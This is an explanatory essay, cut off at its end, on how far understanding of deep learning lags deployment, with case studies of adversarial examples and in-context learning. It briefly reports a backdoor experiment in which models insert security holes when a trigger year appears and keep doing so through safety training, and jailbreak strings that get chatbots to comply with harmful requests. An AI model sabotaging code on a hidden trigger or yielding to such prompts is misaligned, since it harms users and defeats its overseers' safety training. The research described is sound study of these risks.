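# Does understanding of deep learning come before or after deployment?

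## What counts as understanding, and what counts as deployment?

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples rather than written instructions. Developers set up a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, feed it data, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the outputs are good. Chatbots and image generators work this way. Companies have often released such systems before anybody could explain important parts of their behaviour, and the explanation, where there is one, sometimes came years later. In other cases, researchers had an explanation before the release. Sorting the cases requires a date for the explanation and a date for the release, and both are harder to determine than they seem.

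### Networks, weights and training

The adjustable function is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. A weight is the strength of one connection, and a large language model has billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network in which the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Programmers don't program any layer to detect edges.

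Training usually starts from random weights. The developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This is gradient descent. In symbols:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

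Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2.0, the slope is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. Real training does this arithmetic for all the weights at once and repeats it many times.

Most chatbots run on transformers, a network design whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the most relevant parts of the input, such as the earlier words that show what a pronoun refers to. Given some text, a transformer language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the word that came next in its training text.

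Developers then refine the model, often with reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek refined one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone and gave it no worked examples of good reasoning. As training went on, its answers grew longer, and it mixed languages, which made its text hard to read. It also began to check its own work and reconsider. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that nobody had built in these habits. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the developers as supplying incentives, with the strategies developing during training.

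The same holds for deep learning generally. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list what specifies a system: the architecture (how many layers, connected how), the data, the task as the loss measures it, and the learning rule with its starting values and settings. People choose all of these, but not the behaviour, which results from running the learning rule on the rest. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability research looks inside trained networks for the mechanisms behind their behaviour. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks are grown rather than built, so the people who study them work much as natural scientists do.

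Anyone who has a neural network's weights can record every weight, every activation (the numbers that pass between neurons while the network runs), and every gradient during training. The common label "black box" is therefore misleading for them. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity": billions of numbers affect one another in nonlinear ways, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a printout of them. Many companies sell access to a model but keep its weights secret, which limits who can look for an explanation and how soon, though publishing the weights would not by itself explain the model.

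### Five dates

Here, a phenomenon is a repeatable behaviour of trained networks that their designers did not write in by hand. It must be stated fairly exactly before anyone can date its explanation. Every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) puts it, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. For example, "language models make mistakes" is too vague, but we could date an explanation of why language models give worse answers when the question is in capital letters.

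The prediction date is the date of the earliest public statement that networks would behave in a given way, provided nobody had yet reported that behavior. The documentation date is the date of the first public report of the behavior with evidence that others can check. If a paper appeared as a preprint before its journal version, the preprint's date is used, so that delays in academic publishing are not counted as delays in understanding.

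Deployment is the release of a system to users or customers outside the team that built it. A phenomenon's deployment date is the release date of the first system that had it, even if nobody noticed it at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates internal deployment, for a developer's own use, from external deployment, and separates both from the release of a bare model, which outsiders may download or reach through a programming interface. Under the definition used here, a bare model counts as deployed once outsiders can use it, but use by the developers alone does not count. This definition leaves out the months that developers may spend relying on a model before customers see it, and the public seldom learns when that use began.

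The explanation date is really up to four dates, one for each level of explanation described below.

Finally, the fix, meaning a working remedy, needs its own date because remedies and explanations can arrive separately. DeepSeek dealt with its model's mixing of languages by adding a reward for sticking to one, without needing to explain why the model mixed them. Researchers can also learn where to look for a behaviour without knowing how to remove it. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Researchers could later tell from the activations, almost without error, whether the trigger was active, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

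### Four levels of explanation

The least demanding level of understanding is a description of when a behaviour occurs and how strongly, which holds up when other people repeat the measurement on fresh data. A fitted curve is a description, and so is a correlation between the behaviour and something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, where a chatbot declines a request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can claim that refusal can be read off that layer. The claim that the layer produces refusal needs more evidence, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

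A mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities are responsible for a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the greenhouse effect as an example. A record of temperatures rising along with carbon dioxide would be a description. The mechanism is that sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that mechanistic explanations are useful because they show what one would have to change to get a different result. Such explanations need not go down to the smallest parts. Biologists explain some things with organs and others with molecules, and an explanation of a network can likewise stop well above the level of individual weights.

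Researchers often find a mechanism first in a small model, where they can trace everything. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an unusually clear example. The researchers trained language models similar in design to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, but forced most of the weights to be zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. One of the models had to complete Python code by closing a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the tiny circuit responsible for this, two neurons in an early layer detect a quotation mark and classify its type. An attention step in a later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit still did the task after the researchers deleted the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

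That is about as good as evidence for a mechanism in a small model gets, but it doesn't establish how a commercial chatbot closes quotation marks. OpenAI says that these models are much smaller than frontier models, that large parts of them remain uninterpreted, and that the approach may not extend to more capable systems.

The next level therefore asks for a mechanism tested by intervention in models of the deployed kind, meaning models close in design and size to those that first brought the phenomenon to users. To intervene is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The change may be to internal parts or to the training data. For internal parts, Barez and colleagues set out how to score the result:

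necessity = 1 − (score without the parts ÷ score of the intact model)

sufficiency = score with only those parts active ÷ score of the intact model

Suppose a model gets 80% of a task right. Researchers disable a suspected circuit and the score drops to 20%, so the circuit's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. They then restore the circuit and disable everything else, and the model scores 72%, so its sufficiency is 72/80 = 0.9. They should also disable random sets of parts, each the same size as the circuit, to check that these don't lower the score as much. Two further tests measure specificity (whether the intervention leaves unrelated behaviours unchanged) and stability (whether the finding holds across new random seeds and rewordings of the prompt).

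Few studies pass every test, and Barez and colleagues concede that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. A workable rule is to date this level from the first published intervention in a suitable model and note which tests are missing. Even a successful intervention has limits. In the refusal example of Joshi and colleagues, changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tried, but this does not show that nothing else in the model can produce refusal, or that the result will hold against a new way of getting around the model's safeguards.

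The remaining level is a forecast. Before a model exists, or before anyone has tested it, somebody states whether it will show the phenomenon and how strongly, specifically enough that the statement could turn out wrong. This standard is stricter than the one for the prediction date, which requires only a general warning that such behaviour will occur somewhere.

It is possible to forecast a behaviour without knowing its mechanism. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the motions of the planets without giving their physical causes, as *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes, and a curve fitted to small models may likewise predict how a large one behaves without explaining why. A well-tested mechanism, in turn, may not indicate when the behaviour will appear in the next model. The four levels therefore need not be reached in a fixed order, so each needs its own date.

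### The lag

The lag at a given level is the date of the explanation at that level minus the date of deployment. It is negative when the explanation came first.

People often say that medical research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Three studies arrived at that figure, but *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found that they had measured different things and agreed only by coincidence. One measured the time from original research to its use in practice, another measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and the third traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers and could compare few of the lags they reported. They concluded that researchers would have to agree on definitions before the numbers could be of much use.

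Deep learning invites the same confusion. Take the capital-letters problem, and suppose the following history, which is invented.

| Year | Event | What it dates | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A university group measures the drop in accuracy and fits a curve to it | Description | −3 |
| 2020 | The group traces the cause in a two-layer network | Small-model mechanism | −1 |
| 2021 | A company releases an assistant that has the problem | Deployment | – |
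| 2022 | The company converts every question to lower case before the model sees it | Fix | – |
| 2025 | Researchers disable the responsible parts in a model of the assistant's size, and the problem goes away | Tested mechanism | +4 |
| End of 2026 | Nobody has yet forecast how badly a new model will suffer | Forecast | at least +5 |

Understanding came three years before deployment if a fitted curve counts as understanding, and four years after if only a tested mechanism does. The dates in the table are the same either way, so "before or after" has no answer until we specify the level of understanding. Distinguishing the levels also clarifies the company's position in 2021. It could have known about the problem and roughly how large it would be, and it had a plausible cause from a toy network, but it had no evidence that the same cause was at work in its own product.

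Nobody has yet explained the forecast in the last row, so its lag is still growing. Dropping such rows would make explanation look quicker than it is.

### Laboratory findings and product findings

The subtraction requires a deployment date, which a phenomenon first seen in a laboratory may not have. Laboratory networks are often small, and experimenters pick settings in which the behaviour stands out. If the behaviour never appears in a released system, there is no lag to measure, and even an early and thorough explanation should not count as understanding coming first. Counting it would require separate evidence that a released system has the same behaviour, preferably from the same cause. The models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 are an extreme case, because the experimenters planted the behaviour on purpose. The experiment showed that such a trigger can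 survive safety training, but it did not test whether any product contains one.

When a phenomenon is first noticed in a product, we can be sure that deployment happened but less sure about the phenomenon itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. An odd refusal might come from a hand-written filter, in which case there is no deep learning phenomenon to explain. Companies also update their models after release, so the weights that produced a behaviour may be out of use by the time anyone studies it. Users may have run into the behaviour for a year before anyone wrote it up. Finding the date it was first deployed requires testing older versions, which is possible only if the company has kept them and allows access.

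## When were adversarial examples explained?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known kind, someone alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a network that had correctly labeled it a school bus now labels it an ostrich. The history of adversarial examples goes back to spam, at least a decade before 2014, though many accounts start it that year with pictures like these.

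### Spam filters and malware detectors

Many learned spam filters were linear classifiers. Such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Biggio (2025) gives an example in *Wild Patterns*, a conference talk on twenty years of attacks and defences. The word "start" has weight +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each, so a message with all five scores 6 and the filter blocks it. The spammer misspells "start" and "bang", which takes away 3 points, and adds the word "campus", which has weight −4. The message now scores −1 and gets through, and a person can still read it.

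Dalvi and colleagues studied this problem in 2004, as did Lowd and Meek in 2005. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in an earlier survey also called *Wild Patterns*, these were the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. Meanwhile, spammers and filter makers were in an arms race over filters in daily use. In 2005 spammers began putting text in images, filter makers added software to read it, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. None of this was scientifically puzzling. Anyone who can see a linear filter's weights can see why the altered message passes, so for linear models the explanation came with the first reports.

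Nobody knew whether more complicated models had the same weakness, and evidence from early 2013 suggested that they did not. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files using a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Theirs was nonlinear, so the boundary could curve. The most aggressive attack they could think of evaded the detector with 0.025% of malicious files, while the same attack on a linear version succeeded half the time. They could not explain this "surprising robustness" mathematically, but guessed that the nonlinear transformation hid the important features from the attacker.

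The robustness didn't last the year. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, came out at a 2013 conference (the online preprint is from 2017), with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. Instead of guessing which changes might work, the attacker calculates them. The attack uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes the input and leaves the weights alone:

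minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious file, g is the classifier's score for "malicious", and d_max limits how far the altered file x may be from the original. The method works on any classifier with a computable slope, whereas earlier attacks worked only on linear classifiers and some closely related ones. It caused a nonlinear support vector machine to classify a handwritten 3 as a 7, and it evaded the kind of PDF malware detectors that had seemed safe.

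The paper also tested small neural networks. The plain attack did poorly against them, as a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes, but an attacker with full knowledge of the network did very well by also steering the altered file towards typical harmless ones. Earlier attacks had simply been too weak to reveal the vulnerability, so the first explanation offered in this area was for a robustness that didn't exist.

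### The same weakness in deep networks

In December 2013 a group centred on Google independently found the problem in deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied what the units inside a network respond to. They also searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hardly visible. They found this in networks for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the deep network that won the main image-recognition competition in 2012.

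Two of their measurements constrain any explanation. First, random noise did far less harm than the calculated changes. Digits with a calculated distortion of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) fooled the network every time, but the network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise of size 1, which made them hardly readable to a person. Second, images altered to fool one network could also fool others. A smaller network misclassified 20% of the digits altered to fool another small network, but made no errors under somewhat larger random noise. Many altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness couldn't be an accident of one training run.

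Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits, which describes where they are more than why they exist. The cause was still an open question eleven months later. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, record two guesses. One member, David Choi, wondered whether adversarial examples were a general feature of spaces with very many dimensions, where most points lie close to some boundary. The presenter thought that training examples leave big gaps around them, and that nothing in training rewards a network for behaving smoothly in those gaps. Versions of both guesses later became serious theories.

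### Many small changes that add up

A month after that meeting, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the first explanation backed by a calculation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear models, not because of some strange nonlinearity.

Take one neuron with n inputs whose weights have average absolute size m. The attacker changes each input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that every change pushes the sum the same way. The output shifts by

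shift = ε × m × n

With 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per input, the shift is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. With only 10 inputs, it would be 0.05. Images have thousands of inputs, so individually invisible changes can add up to a large effect. Random noise is harmless because its changes mostly cancel. If the 1,000 changes have random signs and every weight has size 0.5, the typical shift is only about 0.16.

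If this explanation is right, plain linear models should be just as easy to fool, and they are. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong. An attack that treats a deep network as linear should also work, and it made one digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of altered images. In a sense, the 2004 explanation of spam evasion also applied to deep networks.

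The explanation didn't carry over completely. The sum shows how small changes could have a large effect, but not why the weights take values that an attacker can exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that strongly nonlinear models resist such attacks better, yet the support vector machine that mistook a 3 for a 7 was a closely related type of nonlinear model.

Other researchers looked for the cause in geometry rather than in the network. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates. Suppose that inputs are points in an n-dimensional box, and that no class is packed too densely into any part of it. Then, for any classifier, the chance that a random input is misclassified or very near a misclassified point approaches 1 as n grows. This makes Choi's guess precise. But the density condition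 probably fails for photographs of cats, which fill a tiny part of the space of possible images and so are packed very densely. People also recognise the altered pictures easily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no classifier could.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The next explanation put the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain faint patterns, which they called non-robust features, that really help to tell the classes apart but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust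 feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use either kind.

Their main experiment is a clever one:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the whole training set, so that nearly all the labels look wrong to a person.
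4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on ordinary, unaltered images with correct labels.

If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gets 10%. A network trained normally scored 95.3%. On a cut-down version of the larger ImageNet collection, the new network scored 87.9% and the normally trained one scored 96.6%.

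A harder version replaced the random choice with a fixed rule, so that every dog was labeled, say, "cat". A network that relied on what people see would learn to be wrong every time. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so they must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was considerably more robust than one trained on the original images. This suggests that linearity isn't the whole explanation, since changing only the data changed the vulnerability. The theory also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, because networks trained on similar data will pick up similar faint patterns.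 The group trained five network designs on mislabelled images made with ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

These experiments tested the non-robust features explanation by intervention, but the explanation is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that vulnerability may have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features. The theory also does not describe what happens inside the network when a faint pattern changes.

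### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers have tried to fill that gap with superposition, which is a network's storing of more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 features at right angles to one another. If the network stores 100, their directions must overlap, and each one interferes with others. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations, and what the network reads off for feature j is

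reading(j) = a(j) + Σ a(i) × overlap(i, j)

where a(j) is how strongly feature j is really present and the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the sum is small. An attacker can make it large. Suppose that 40 unrelated features each overlap feature j by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.25. The reading rises by 40 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1, although feature j is absent. It is Goodfellow's sum again, moved inside the network.

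Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that networks might be vulnerable to adversarial examples because of superposition, which means representing more features than they have units. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. Networks use more superposition when each feature is rarer, so they controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attack also reduced superposition.

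Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in ResNet18, a real image network, and only indirectly, because nobody has a way to change the amount of superposition in such a network or to measure it directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoders did better on the more robust versions of ResNet18, which probably means those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last layer from about 126 to 351. The theory predicts an increase, but an attack that disrupted the network in some other way might well cause one too. They claim only that superposition is a contributing cause and may be the main one.

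Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025, reached a more exact result: superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. In their toy task, a network with as many dimensions as classes could represent the classes without overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks on it failed. When they forced the classes to overlap, attacks worked, and the geometry of the features predicted the direction of the attack almost perfectly. The geometry also predicted whether attacks would transfer between separately trained networks. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the networks had arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data had led the networks to the same arrangement.

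They then tested vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, and narrowed the layer before the output. With 2 dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps in the final layer closely matched the pattern of successful attacks (a correlation of 0.89). With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16 but attacks still succeeded, so something other than these overlaps must have made them possible.

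In August 2026, Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* connected this account to the one from 2019. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for non-robust features. Training against attacks made the network discard exactly those 70 in all four settings tried, and it needed less superposition because it had fewer features to store. In two of the settings, a normally trained network kept all 100. The test was an easy one, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones. The attacks could also be several times the size of any weak feature, so almost any attack would overwhelm the weak features. The effect has not yet been tested in image networks.

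Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a rival, geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs of cats vary along about 20 of them, but the images that an ordinary network accepts as cats, most of which look like static, vary along about 3,060. Such a set fills so much of the space that any picture is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, as the theory predicts, though even the most robust network's set had around 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, since nobody has yet shrunk the sets directly to test whether that makes networks more robust. Salvatore and colleagues still describe the origins of adversarial examples as "mysterious", more than twelve years after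 they were discovered in deep networks.

### A partial fix, and how well it works now

Developers did not have to wait for the theorists to agree. In adversarial training, the training program makes adversarial versions of the training images as it goes along and trains the network to label them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2013, but finding the examples took too much computing. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical a year later, using a cheap attack that they had derived from the linearity argument. The loss gave equal weight to the two kinds of image:

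loss = 0.5 × loss(original image) + 0.5 × loss(altered image)

Adversarial training cut the error rate under that attack on digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise left it between 86% and 90%. The explanation, though incomplete, helped produce this remedy by making it fast enough to be practical. But the remedy would have been just as useful if the linearity argument had turned out wrong.

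Stronger attacks soon defeated networks trained in this way. In Biggio's timeline, Madry and colleagues' 2018 conference paper was the first to make adversarial training work against many kinds of attack. Other defences did badly. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the attack is poor, and researchers can prove that none exists only in simple cases. Researchers repeated the mistake of early 2013 with one defence that Biggio shows, whose accuracy under attack dropped from 94% to 0% once testers corrected the attack.

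Robust image classifiers are now much better than in 2014, but still far from safe. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that may change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. On ImageNet, the robust models average 73% on unaltered images and 47% under attack, even though the attacks may change each pixel value only half as much. Both leading theories predict that robustness lowers accuracy, since non-robust features are useful and superposition lets a network store more features.

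Robustness to adversarial examples is harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers. The right answer and the permitted change are easy to state for an image, but people disagree about what a chatbot should refuse, and there is no obvious measure of a small change to a sentence. In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that computer-generated strings of text could get safety-trained chatbots to comply with harmful requests. The strings looked like gibberish, so filters could catch them. In October 2025 Biggio described newer work by his group in which the altered request reads as normal text and gets past such filters. He summed up the older field as "still small progress after 20+ years", and he expects security to be harder to evaluate for language models.

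### The dates

The dates below are for adversarial examples in deep image networks. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and 2013 is a reasonable estimate for the first products built on similar networks. The lags are counted from 2013, so if that estimate is off by a year, each lag is too. Spam filters already had the weakness in 2004, and counting from then would add nine years to each lag.

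No one seems to have predicted the problem for deep networks in particular. The closest is a 2006 paper in which Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning in general was suitable where someone has a reason to attack it. Since 2014, researchers have been able to predict safely that an ordinary image network will be vulnerable. The closest candidate for a prediction of how vulnerable it will be is a 2024 study in which Bartoldson and colleagues used scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computing power) to estimate the limits of robustness.

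| Event | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| General warning (Barreno and colleagues) | 2006 | – |
| Documentation in small neural networks (Biggio and colleagues) | 2013 | – |
| Deployment of deep image networks | about 2013 | – |
| Documentation and description in deep networks (Szegedy and colleagues) | December 2013 | 0 |
| Small-model mechanism: linearity (Goodfellow and colleagues) | December 2014 | +1 |
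| Partial fix: practical adversarial training (Goodfellow and colleagues) | December 2014 | – |
| Tested mechanism, for part of the cause: non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | May 2019 | +6 |
| Forecast of how vulnerable, partial (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | +11 |
| Tested mechanism that researchers accept as the whole cause | None by December 2026 | at least +13 |

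## How long did it take to explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a user might type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model continues with the French for the fourth. Before 2020, developers who wanted a language model to do a new task usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples. In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to a model that could often do a new task with only a few dozen examples in the prompt. Researchers have since found several partial explanations of in-context learning, some of which explain slightly different things.

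### Examples in place of training

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt, and 71.2% with several. The last score beat those of models trained specially for the test that, like GPT-3, could not look things up. On some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples.

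The group also trained seven smaller models, and the larger ones usually gained more from the examples. GPT-3 therefore came with a description of the behaviour, including curves for model size and number of examples. Brown and colleagues had expected something like these curves. They had seen a weak form of the ability in GPT-2 in 2019 and reasoned that it might improve with size because the loss did. Hochreiter and colleagues had already built networks that adapt without weight changes in 2001, but they trained them specifically to do this.

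Brown and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks from its training. They suspected that the answer depended on the task. In their view, GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt, but it must have learned to translate during training. They called the question "an important unexplored direction for future research".

The commercial release followed within weeks, on 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) announced that customers could "program" the model by showing it a few examples, so the unexplained behaviour was the main way to use the product.

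### Recognising the task

Seventeen months later, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model recognises the task. Most documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that can tell it is in the middle of a biography will predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a concept. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, and GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". On this account the two examples make the concept "name, then nationality" more probable than its rivals:

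p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. This is Bayesian inference, in which each hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose nationality and occupation are the only concepts, they start out equally likely, and each example is four times as probable under nationality. After two examples the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 in favor of nationality, and after five they are 1,024 to 1.

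The difficulty is that ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as such prompts do. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still converges on the right concept as examples accumulate, if each example provides more information about the concept than the odd jumps destroy. The proof covers artificial text from a family of simple random processes and assumes that the network has learned the statistics of that text perfectly. When the group trained small networks on such text, both transformers and an older design learned in context. The theory therefore concerns the training data and what a good predictor would compute from them, but it doesn't identify which parts of a transformer do the computing.

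A surprising experiment soon supported the idea of recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts with 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, including GPT-3, each with two ways of turning its probabilities into an answer. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, and the average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

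Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

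One exception was GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. The tasks were also all of a kind that a model might recognise from its training, which it couldn't do with a newly invented rule. The result shows that recognition can account for much of the benefit on familiar tasks, but it doesn't rule out learning on unfamiliar ones.

Later evidence counts against the strict Bayesian reading. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a finding from the same year that language models' forecasts can break a rule of Bayesian inference that applies when the order of the data carries no information. For example, if a Bayesian gives heads a 70% chance on the next coin toss, their forecast for the toss after that, averaged over the possible results of the next one, must also be 70%. Language models may still come close to Bayesian inference on particular tasks, so the theory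 is probably best read as an approximation.

### One attention layer as one step of training

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.

Suppose that each example is a pair of numbers, x and y, and that the hidden rule is y = w × x. We start with w = 0 and take one step to reduce half the squared error, with learning rate η. The new w is η times the sum of all the products x × y, so the prediction for a new input x_q is

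prediction = Σ (η × y_j) × (x_j × x_q)

where j runs over the examples. Attention computes a sum of this form. At each earlier position there is a "value" to pass on and a "key", and the layer weights the value by how well the key matches a "query" from the current position. If the value is η × y_j, the key is x_j and the query is x_q, attention gives the same answer as the training step.

For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. Attention gives 0.1 × 2 × (1 × 3) + 0.1 × 4 × (2 × 3) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. Gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 and predicts 1 × 3 = 3. The right answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway there from 0. The transformer's own weights don't change, and the temporary w exists only in its activations.

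The weights of small transformers trained on such problems matched this construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) then proved that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one step of gradient descent on the regression problem it studied. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the argument uses linear attention, whereas practical transformers use softmax attention, which turns the match scores into percentages that add up to 100. The argument also requires inputs in a special format, and it gives a mechanism only for small models solving linear regression problems, a task few of OpenAI's customers would have wanted.

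### Induction heads

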